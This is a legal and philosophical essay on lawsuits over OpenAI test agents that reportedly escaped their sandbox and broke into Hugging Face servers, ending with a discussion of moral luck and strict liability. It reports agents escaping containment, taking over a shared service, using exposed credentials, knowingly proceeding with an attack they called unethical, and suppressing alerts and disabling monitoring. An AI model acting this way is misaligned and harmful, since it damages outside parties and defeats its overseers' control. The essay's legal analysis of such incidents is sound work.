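The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes break-ins and lets victims sue. Its offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and either obtaining information from it or recklessly damaging it. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a serious risk.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, sets out how a prosecutor could use the second offence. OpenAI told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off the model's safeguards and left it with a restricted connection to the outside. That could amount to disregarding a known risk.

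However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. If a law prohibited intentionally entering a farm and recklessly damaging the crops, the acid company would not have broken it, even if it was reckless about its wall and its acid damaged the crops, because it never intended to enter the farm. OpenAI can likewise say that it built a sandbox to keep its agents out of other people's computers. It did want the agents to hack, but only the practice targets it had given them.

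Cohen and colleagues think that two earlier cases help a prosecutor. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to spread without doing harm, so it checked each machine for an existing copy. In case administrators faked a positive result, he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and machines around the country slowed down or crashed. Morris said he never meant to damage anything. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required intent only for the access, not for the damage.

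In the other case, a Georgia court let car owners pursue a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged their cars' systems, though Porsche hadn't intended the damage.

These cases show that a mistaken prediction of safety is no defence for somebody who meant to get into the computer. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche sent its update to the cars on purpose, so neither case shows how a court should treat a company that tried to contain its program. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

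A prosecutor might argue that someone who is practically certain of a result intends it, even if he doesn't want it. On 7 July OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken control of the service that connected them to the internet. That made another escape a serious possibility, but it did not make a break-in at another company close to certain. OpenAI had also just spent two days fixing the security holes it had found.

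In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order can affect which cases prosecutors bring, but not what they must prove.

Predicted safety matters more to the question of recklessness. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down what containment they are relying on and the risk assessment behind every decision to reduce safeguards, because this record can be an effective defence. The record could also hurt them, because a memo explaining why the test could safely resume on 7 July would have to mention the takeover of the shared service, and a jury would want to know why two days of repairs seemed enough.

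Hugging Face could bring its own claim under the Act if its losses reached $5,000 in a year, and investigating 41 compromised servers probably cost at least that much. It would generally have to sue within two years of discovering the damage. It would also have to prove intentional access. Proving that OpenAI had designed its sandbox badly would not be enough, because the Act rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

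### Knowing access under California law

LASST relies on California Penal Code section 502. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports three allegations under it: that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused them to be accessed, that it took or used data, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for things like viruses.

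The words "causes to be accessed" make this statute a better fit than the federal one, because OpenAI can violate it without any employee accessing Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI must still have acted knowingly, which means it must have known the facts that made its conduct a violation, even if it didn't know it was breaking the law.

According to Lotz, the complaint makes this argument in two ways. It alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Some agents called the attack unauthorised or unethical in their written reasoning, which supports the first claim. That helps LASST only if a court treats what an AI system writes about its own conduct as knowledge and attributes that knowledge to OpenAI.

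The claim about employees is more conventional. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI says it knew that agents had gone online without permission, but that its staff found the Hugging Face credentials only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI could therefore have known that its agents sometimes escaped without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

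Wilful blindness might close that gap. In 2011 the US Supreme Court said it requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid finding out. Carelessness and even recklessness are not enough. OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not use on these tests. Leaving it off to avoid learning what the agents were doing might qualify. Leaving it off because nobody thought about it, or because staff expected too many false alarms during a hacking test, probably wouldn't. Internal emails may show why it was off, if LASST's case gets far enough for it to demand them.

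Honest belief therefore matters much more here than in negligence. Menlove could not escape liability for his burning hayrick by saying he had used his best judgment. An OpenAI engineer who sincerely but foolishly believed that the repairs of 5 to 7 July had solved the problem would not have known of the break-in or thought it highly probable.

### What California's autonomy law bars

California Civil Code section 1714.46, which the legislature passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the defence OpenAI might prefer, that the agents were responsible.

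Companies have tried this defence. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the argument, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

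Section 1714.46 doesn't affect other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) therefore describes the law as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence, and notes that the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the design of the system.

OpenAI could argue that the harm would have happened even with the precaution a plaintiff says it should have taken. It would have more trouble arguing that the agents' decisions broke the chain of causation. Courts accept that an extraordinary later event can sometimes relieve the original wrongdoer of responsibility, but if that event is the AI acting on its own, the argument looks like the barred autonomy defence.

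Foreseeability depends on how generally a court describes the harm. Yao points out that a developer often can't predict the particular steps an agent will take. Others have answered that failures of this kind are foreseeable as a class even if each one is a surprise. Hugging Face's chief executive helped OpenAI's case a little when he said on television that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). But a break-in is the type of harm one would expect from an escaped hacking agent, and as in Rylands, the operator doesn't usually have to foresee how the harm will come about.

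The fault of others could reduce what OpenAI pays. The agents got out through unknown flaws in software that another company had made, and they used Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. Suppose Hugging Face sued for $2 million in financial losses, and a jury assigned 70% of the fault to OpenAI, 10% to the software supplier and 20% to Hugging Face. Hugging Face would lose its own 20% and could collect

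0.8 × $2 million = $1.6 million

from OpenAI, which could then try to recover $200,000 from the supplier. This is an argument about other people's carelessness, not about the agents' independence, so section 1714.46 allows it.

The section also doesn't establish the knowledge that section 502 requires. LASST argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible", but this goes further than the text. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case after a defence is removed, and claiming that nobody at OpenAI knew is different from claiming that the AI did it. A court may still find the two claims hard to separate, because the main reason nobody at OpenAI knew is that the agents were acting on their own.

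The phrase "harm to the plaintiff" is also a problem. The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST complains that it had to spend staff time on the aftermath. OpenAI may therefore say that the section was written for plaintiffs like Hugging Face. No court has interpreted the section in a case like this one.

### Why an AI agent is not an employee

If the agents had been people, much of this difficulty would disappear. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and had forbidden the conduct. In an English case from 1862, a London bus company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but one driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The instructions were a kind of containment, but the company still had to pay because the driver had been doing its business,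 however badly.

Suppose OpenAI had hired 700 human security testers and told them to attack only its practice machines, but they had knowingly broken into Hugging Face to learn how their work would be scored. OpenAI could argue that they had gone off on a "frolic", the old legal term for conduct too far from the job to be the employer's responsibility. That would be difficult to argue, since they were hired to hack and broke in to get through the assigned test. A court could well hold OpenAI liable for their deliberate wrongdoing even if no manager knew of it.

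The rule makes an employer answer for a wrong by another person, so it doesn't extend to AI agents, which are not legal persons. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, nobody can sue it, and it cannot be an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

If the law treats the agents as instruments, their acts are OpenAI's, much as the router's orders were Knight Capital's. That may be enough for a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. But an instrument has no knowledge or intention that the law could attribute to its owner. Under laws that require knowing or intentional conduct, a company could therefore be better off using an AI agent than an employee, which is a strange advantage to give a company that chose to automate.

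Yao would reduce this gap by analogy. When an agent changes its own goals without checking with a person, he would apply the rules on employees' frolics and detours, along with strict liability for defective products. The agent's log would be the main evidence of where it left the authorised task. This approach would suit the Hugging Face case because the agents repeatedly explain in the transcripts what they were trying to do.

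It is less clear that the analogy would make developers pay more often. An employer is usually not liable for an employee's true frolic, so the further an agent strayed from its task, the stronger the developer's defence would be. Victims of the most alarming behaviour might then get no compensation unless product liability applied. Courts could avoid this by considering instead whether the misconduct was a typical risk of the business, as a break-in is when a company runs hundreds of hacking agents. California already takes a similar approach with employees.

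### Negligence and the missing monitors

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind for which the law gives damages. They do not have to prove knowledge or intent.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the models' filters, since they stop a model from acting and so would have prevented it from measuring the models' hacking ability. This reason doesn't extend to the monitors, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff can leave the test result intact. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI disabled the safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. The complaint about supervision is much the stronger of the two.

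OpenAI could reply that monitors would have raised constant alarms about agents that were supposed to be hacking. That would be a reason to tune the monitors to look for outside targets, and perhaps to delay the test while doing so. In the Hand formula, the burden B is mostly the cost of adapting software that OpenAI already used elsewhere, and the probability P was plainly not small after 5 July. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have given warning of the attack, which makes causation easier to prove, though it tuned that monitoring with hindsight.

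Resuming without monitors on 7 July therefore looks unreasonable. But a jury would have to judge each decision by what OpenAI knew at the time, and not treat the attack as proof that every earlier decision was careless.

The kind of damage might be the harder part of a negligence case. California courts are reluctant to award damages for financial loss unless the defendant's carelessness also injured the plaintiff or damaged the plaintiff's property. Starting in 2015, a gas well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked for about four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses sued for lost income, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that they could not recover it in negligence.

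Hugging Face would have to show that its losses were of a different kind. Its investigators' bills are a financial loss, but the agents also ran commands on its machines, altered a private code repository and copied data. It could argue that this interfered with its property directly, while the shops near Aliso Canyon had merely lost customers. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, and none of the three suits puts Hugging Face's own losses before a court. (Whether such tests should bring strict liability instead is a separate debate.)

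### Standing and the order LASST wants

Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502, and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It therefore sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are "unlawful" under another statute, "unfair" or "fraudulent". LASST does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Under this law, private plaintiffs can obtain only injunctions and the return of money or property.

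Under a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says it meets this condition because its staff had to put aside dozens of hours of other work to give briefings on the attack, some to regulators. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to be a response to a threat to the group's mission and separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

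That precedent gives LASST a real chance, but OpenAI can reply that groups like LASST exist to explain AI dangers to regulators, so the attack may have changed the subject of LASST's briefings without requiring extra resources. If a court agrees, the suit could end before anyone considers who was responsible for the agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says he went ahead with the suit because Hugging Face wasn't going to sue and "somebody" should.

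LASST also claims that OpenAI's practices are unfair because other people bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. This is a version of the polluter-pays principle. Lotz explains that the claim alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. To get it, LASST has to show a threat of future harm, and its complaint cites other incidents as evidence that agents will probably break out again. But the order would cover only knowing access, so if nobody at OpenAI knew about the July break-in until it was over, the break-in might not have violated it. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That order could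 cover careless testing, but a judge might find it too vague to enforce. Compliance would be easier to check if an order simply required monitoring.

OpenAI has called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". Whitmer told reporters that his legal theory would apply equally to incidents at other AI companies, so OpenAI's competitors may also want the lawsuit to fail.

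### Public nuisance and the value of dangerous tests

The California Attorney General's complaint relies on public nuisance, an old legal idea that doesn't require him to show that the state lost money. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that fills a town with smoke. A public official can ask a court to order the person responsible to end it.

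A court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by comparing the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing is unreasonable because the harm it could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs its social value.

The result may depend on whether the court weighs testing as a whole or only the decision to test without monitors. Suppose that testing models before their release prevents $100 million of harm a year. Testing them without monitors exposes outsiders to $10 million of expected harm, and monitoring would prevent nearly all of that for $3 million. OpenAI wins if the court weighs testing as a whole, because the benefit is ten times the expected harm. But if the court weighs only the decision to do without monitors, the state wins, because OpenAI saved $3 million by exposing other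 people to nearly $10 million of expected harm that monitoring would have prevented.

California's phrase "unsafe testing" suggests the narrower comparison, which seems right because the state is not trying to end testing, and the value of a good test does not justify running it badly. The Restatement (Second) treats nuisances between neighbours similarly, in that a useful activity can be unreasonable if the operator could practicably have avoided serious harm without undue hardship. This approach brings public nuisance close to the Hand formula, but the remedy differs because the court can order the operator to remove the danger before anyone else is harmed.

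OpenAI can argue that nuisance law was never meant for cases like this. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because the court didn't want nuisance law to govern lawful products. California's courts have been more favourable to governments that bring such claims. In 2017 an appeals court there held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they, or companies they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing that it was dangerous. The three companies later settled for $305 million.

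In both cases the harm came from products that the companies no longer controlled. OpenAI was running these agents on its own computers when they attacked outsiders, which is closer to smoke drifting from a factory. The state's case may be weaker on the requirement that a "considerable number of people" be affected. Hugging Face is one company, so California needs to rely on the other incidents, the risk to everyone with an internet connection, or both. It therefore matters a great deal what the 80 or more losses of control were. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, says that according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

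OpenAI's predictions before July matter little to a request to remove a current danger, because by November it was well known that agents could escape. The company's better argument is that it has already removed the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" and its promises of more isolated test environments and faster intervention. If those measures work, a judge may have little left to order.

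California responds by citing OpenAI's own findings. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. These disclosures help show whether the new safeguards are enough, but seeing them used in a lawsuit might make a company hesitate to publish its next results, as Ramakrishnan feared.

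The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little. His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has engaged constructively with the state. A judge will be able to check which description is fairer.

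Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure test environments. OpenAI has already announced both measures, but a court order would let someone other than OpenAI decide whether it had carried them out.

### When the safety claim is the alleged wrong

California also sues under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", in secure sandboxes and with robust monitoring. Under this part of the claim, those assurances of safety would violate the law if they were untrue, rather than excuse the company.

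For this claim, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive ordinary members of the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them, or that any particular customer relied on what it said. An honest belief that the sandbox would hold is therefore not a complete defence, though it could affect the penalty, because judges consider how wilful a violation was.

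The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will matter. A forecast such as "We expect our sandbox to hold" can be wrong without being misleading. "We monitor our models during testing" describes what the company does, and OpenAI has admitted that its misconduct monitors weren't running on these tests. But the phrases about strict control and constant oversight are the state's summary. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitors many of its models, it may have told the truth and still left readers with too favourable an impression, and the state would have to argue that this impression was deceptive.

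The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of them, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly trouble OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost it far more, because a court can count each communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the rate at only $1,250, but there were about 240,000 violations.

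California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, since the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. The state might claim part of the revenue from models that OpenAI developed faster by testing them carelessly, but it would have to estimate how much faster.

OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out is not normally a legal defence. A driver can't avoid a speeding ticket by arguing that other drivers were speeding too, unless the police stopped him for some improper reason. IBTimes UK noted after the suit was filed that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.

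### Florida's request to stop new models

On 1 June, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of selling ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists the legal claims, which include negligence and public nuisance. These original claims did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened later.

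A federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). After that, in September, Uthmeier added the attack to his case. He asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. His other requests include keeping minors off ChatGPT and forbidding claims that it is safe and reliable (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

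A judge grants a temporary injunction before trial, on incomplete evidence, so the party asking for one must normally show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public. The request about minors follows naturally from the original suit, but the request about model development is harder to connect to it, because a judge could find that ChatGPT had harmed Florida teenagers and still doubt that this justified halting research in California.

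Uthmeier's best evidence comes from people close to the company. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He wrote in September of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control, and doubted that OpenAI was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. An operator can hardly rely on expected safety as a defence when a member of its foundation's board has publicly warned of danger. The motion also cites calls by OpenAI's leaders for government action on AI, and presents the halt it seeks as a way to hold them to those calls.

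However, warnings about future models do not prove that Florida will suffer irreparable harm before a trial. OpenAI can also point out that it announced a pause in training its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed his motion. Courts are wary of such promises, because a company that stops voluntarily can usually start again when the case is over. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. It was also confident when it resumed testing on 7 July, and Florida wants someone independent to make that judgment next time. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no decision on it.

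## Whether a careful operator should answer for bad luck

The lawsuits against OpenAI rely heavily on its mistakes, such as resuming the July test with its monitors off. It is harder to say what a laboratory should owe if it made no mistakes and its test did harm anyway.

Suppose two laboratories, Ash and Birch, each measure how well a new model can hack. They use the same sandbox, the same monitoring and equally good staff, and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm. Ash's test ends without incident. In Birch's, an agent happens to try an odd sequence of commands, finds a flaw that nobody knew about, and gets into the computers of a hospital group, where it does $500 million of damage.

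### An argument for treating both laboratories alike

Birch could argue that it should be in the same position as Ash:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Ash and Birch controlled the same things and handled them in the same way. Neither controlled what made their results different.
3. So Ash and Birch are equally responsible.

Philosophers call the first premise the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) supports it with everyday cases. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of only one of the cars, it seems wrong to think worse of the driver who kills the dog.

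Birch and Ash both chose to run a dangerous test, so a critic of the second premise can't use that choice to distinguish them.

The conclusion is weaker than Birch would like, because Ash and Birch would be equally responsible whether each paid nothing or each gave the hospitals $250 million.

### Nagel and Williams on moral luck

People often judge one another by results. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) imagines someone who has carelessly left a bath running with a baby in it. As he runs back upstairs, he knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it hasn't. He was equally careless either way. Similarly, the law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the attempt failed only because a bird flew into the bullet's path.

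Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. He doesn't think we can simply give up the Control Principle, because our confidence in blaming someone weakens whenever we discover another way they lacked control.

But Nagel thinks that if we apply the principle consistently, there is almost nothing left to judge, because luck affects people's circumstances and characters as well as the results of what they do. An officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a harmless life if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Even Birch's carefulness may have been partly luck, if it hired a good head of security only because another company turned her down. Nagel offers no solution to this problem.

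His examples are still useful for judging Birch. He describes a truck driver who kills a child. If the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death and not just for the brakes. If he was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, blame corresponds roughly to

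fault × seriousness of the outcome

On this pattern, bad luck can make an operator look much worse only if the operator was careless. Birch's fault is zero, so its blame would also be zero, whether the damage is $500 or $500 million.

Nagel does not apply this pattern to every decision. When Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement in 1938, he couldn't know what Hitler would do next. Nagel thinks Chamberlain would have betrayed the Czechs in any case, but his decision would not have been as great a moral disaster if Hitler had died soon afterwards. Someone who makes such a choice stakes his moral position on the outcome. Chamberlain's decision seems more comparable to a decision to build a new and dangerous kind of model than to a routine test with known odds.

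Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, also wrote about gambles of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* discusses his best-known example, a painter based loosely on Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to paint on a Pacific island. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will become a great artist, and Williams thought that only success could justify his choice. Williams distinguished two kinds of bad luck that could make him fail, extrinsic and intrinsic. If the painter injures his hand on the voyage, the luck is extrinsic, and he never finds out whether he was right to go. If he turns out to have no talent, the luck is intrinsic, and the project itself was a mistake.

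Similarly, if lightning had disabled the monitors at the Birch laboratory, the accident would reveal little about whether its sandbox was good enough, but one in which an agent found a flaw in the sandbox reveals a great deal. Ash has the same sandbox, so it has as much reason as Birch to stop testing until somebody fixes the flaw. A regulator that shut down only Birch would be confusing whether a laboratory should be allowed to continue testing with whether it should be punished.

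Williams also thought that success might justify the painter's choice to himself but not to the family he left behind, who could still have grounds to complain. Similarly, Birch may be right to believe that the test was worth running and still owe the hospitals something.

Like Nagel, Williams discussed a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, because he was the one who did it. *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally* (Wojtowicz, 2018) examines Williams's contrast between this feeling and looking at your own action as if it were anybody else's. Other people will tell the driver it wasn't his fault, but they would think it strange if he agreed at once and drove on. They expect him to want to do something for the child's parents. Agent-regret doesn't establish how much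 he should do, let alone that he owes damages, but it does suggest that he is in a different position from everyone else even though he is blameless.

### Equal blame but unequal duties to repair

Birch's argument is convincing if "responsible" means "to blame", and in that sense both laboratories are blameless. But "responsible" can also mean "bound to put things right". The first premise then amounts to a claim that nobody should have to put right harm caused by bad luck, which is what Birch needs to prove.

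Several philosophers separate responsibility for an outcome from blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a murderer is responsible for more than someone who tries to kill and fails, because the murderer caused a death, but is not more blameworthy. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends a kind of responsibility that need not make anyone deserve blame or punishment. It concerns how a person should act given their connection to an outcome, rather than how others should treat them.

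Punishment, like blame, should not depend on luck. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence merely because the harm he intended happened not to occur. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, punishes some attempts as severely as the completed crime. This view makes it hard to defend the part of BP's civil penalty that depended on how many barrels of oil escaped. Neither Ash nor Birch deserves punishment.

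Nagel is more critical of holding people accountable for results regardless of fault. He compares it to strict liability, which he thinks may have legal uses but "seems irrational as a moral position". In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, Keating (2006) replies that negligence law also relies on luck. He borrows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's story of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both take their eyes off the road to look at a shoe sale. Fortune drives on without an accident, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Fate owes $5 million in damages, which is enough to bankrupt him.

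Fate and Fortune were equally careless, and luck alone decided which of them would owe $5 million. Such lapses are very common. Keating cites a US government study from 1970 that found that even a "good" driver in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. So anyone who rejects strict liability because it makes payment depend on luck should also object to ordinary damages for negligence.

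Fate did something wrong, but glancing at some shoes is too minor a wrong to account for a $5 million debt. The size of the debt comes almost entirely from the injury, and Fate's fault mainly explains why he is the one who owes it. In Birch's case, the question is whether anything other than fault could explain why Birch should owe the debt.

Even if everyone agrees that nobody is to blame for the damage to the hospitals, someone still has to bear the $500 million loss. If Birch doesn't pay, the loss falls on the hospitals or their insurers, unless taxpayers step in. The hospitals were just as unlucky as Birch, so Birch's bad luck doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

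### Taking the losses with the gains

One reason to choose Birch comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argues in *Responsibility and Fault* (2002) that someone can be responsible for an outcome simply because they intervened in the world. Acting means taking on certain risks, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. Honoré calls this "outcome responsibility".

He compares acting to betting. People take credit for their successes even if they were partly lucky, so they should accept their failures too. If Birch's agent had stumbled on a discovery worth $500 million, Birch would have kept the money without giving the hospitals a share. It seems unfair for Birch to benefit from good luck like this but leave other people to deal with its accidents.

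Honoré thought this system was fair because most people gain more from it than they lose. That is plausible for a person who makes thousands of small decisions over a lifetime, but less so for a small laboratory whose first accident could cost far more than it will ever earn.

Another difficulty is that victims act too. The hospitals connected their computers to the internet and gained from doing so, and the farmer chose to grow vegetables beside an acid store. If intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible, the hospitals are also responsible for the outcome, since it would not have happened if they had kept paper records. Outcome responsibility can explain why Birch has something to answer for, but not why Birch should pay for all the damage.

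Honoré held that responsibility for an outcome does not by itself settle moral blame or legal liability. To justify strict liability, he added that some activities create a special risk of harm. His argument therefore depends on what makes a risk special.

### Risks that run in only one direction

George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, proposed an answer based on fairness. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972), he argues that victims have a right to compensation for harm from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks that are greater than those the victims impose in return, and different in kind.

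Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither pilot should have to pay for a collision unless one of them flew badly. A plane also endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the plane. If it crashes into a house, the plane's owner should pay even if nobody made a mistake.

Fletcher thinks this explains the reservoir case. The mill owners brought a large body of water into coal-mining country, where the neighbours weren't used to such a danger and created nothing like it themselves. If everyone nearby had owned a mill and a dam, each would have threatened the others with flooding. Strict liability would then only have swapped one risk for another, because each owner would have been less likely to bear his own flood damage but more likely to pay for someone else's. The same idea may explain why American courts consider whether a dangerous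 activity is in common usage.

Birch's test imposed a nonreciprocal risk on the hospitals, because they don't release hacking agents that could endanger Birch. If the agent had broken into Ash instead, Ash would have had a weaker claim, because Ash's own tests put Birch in the same danger.

Fletcher does not count the social value of the activity, so Birch could not avoid paying by proving that its test was useful. He does accept unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. That could help an operator like the tannery in Cambridge Water, which had no way to know that its solvent threatened a distant borehole. But Birch knew that an agent might escape, since it had built a sandbox to prevent that.

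Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, objects that this theory doesn't justify treating Ash and Birch differently. If the unfairness lies in exposing other people to a one-sided risk, Ash did that too. In one of her examples, a man who brings home an ocelot, a kind of wild cat, has an unfair advantage over his neighbours from that day on, whether or not the animal ever hurts anyone. She concludes that on Fletcher's logic people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms".

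Such a tax would be easy to calculate if everybody knew the odds. Each laboratory should pay

0.001 × $500 million = $500,000

for each test. If laboratories ran 1,000 such tests, they would pay $500 million in total, which is enough to compensate the victims of one accident, the average number. Luck would no longer decide which laboratory paid. This is what Birch's own argument implies if the laboratories should pay anything.

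However, someone would have to set the tax before the test, using an estimate of the risk. If Birch persuaded the tax office that the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000, its bill would fall from $500,000 to $5,000. Banks had the same motive to choose risk models that understated their risk. Damages are harder to manipulate this way because they depend on the harm that occurred. A court can make Birch pay $500 million without knowing whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This practical advantage is a better reason to charge only Birch than any based on reciprocity.

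Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle altogether. He argues that two considerations override it, namely how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The first would matter if the hospitals had ignored a free software update that would have kept the agent out. The second would matter for a rescue helicopter that serves a mountain village. It endangers the villagers and they don't endanger it, but they are also the people it rescues.

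Testing can benefit its potential victims too, since a laboratory that finds out how a model attacks computers can help others to defend theirs. Suppose that Birch's agent was equally likely to reach any one of 1,000 hospital groups. Before the test, each group's expected loss was

(0.001 × $500 million) / 1,000 = $500

If the test gave each group $600 worth of better security, each would have come out ahead on average, even without a right to compensation. The group that the agent attacked could not easily claim that the test was against its interests when it began.

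A hospital group that has lost $500 million could still object that nobody had asked it to accept the risk, and $600 of better security does little to make up for the loss. Keating distinguishes what is rational for a person to risk for his own purposes from what is reasonable to impose on others, who have their own lives and may value the benefits differently. Shared benefits weaken the case for strict liability but don't remove it, especially if the operator keeps most of the gain.

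### Making whoever profits pay

A simpler argument is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does. India's Chief Justice Bhagwati relied partly on this argument when writing about chemical plants, and it is one of the arguments for the polluter-pays principle.

The argument for making a careful operator pay works best when the operator gains from the harmful act itself. In 1905 a storm struck the harbour at Duluth, Minnesota, and a ship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock for safety. The waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. Minnesota's highest court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

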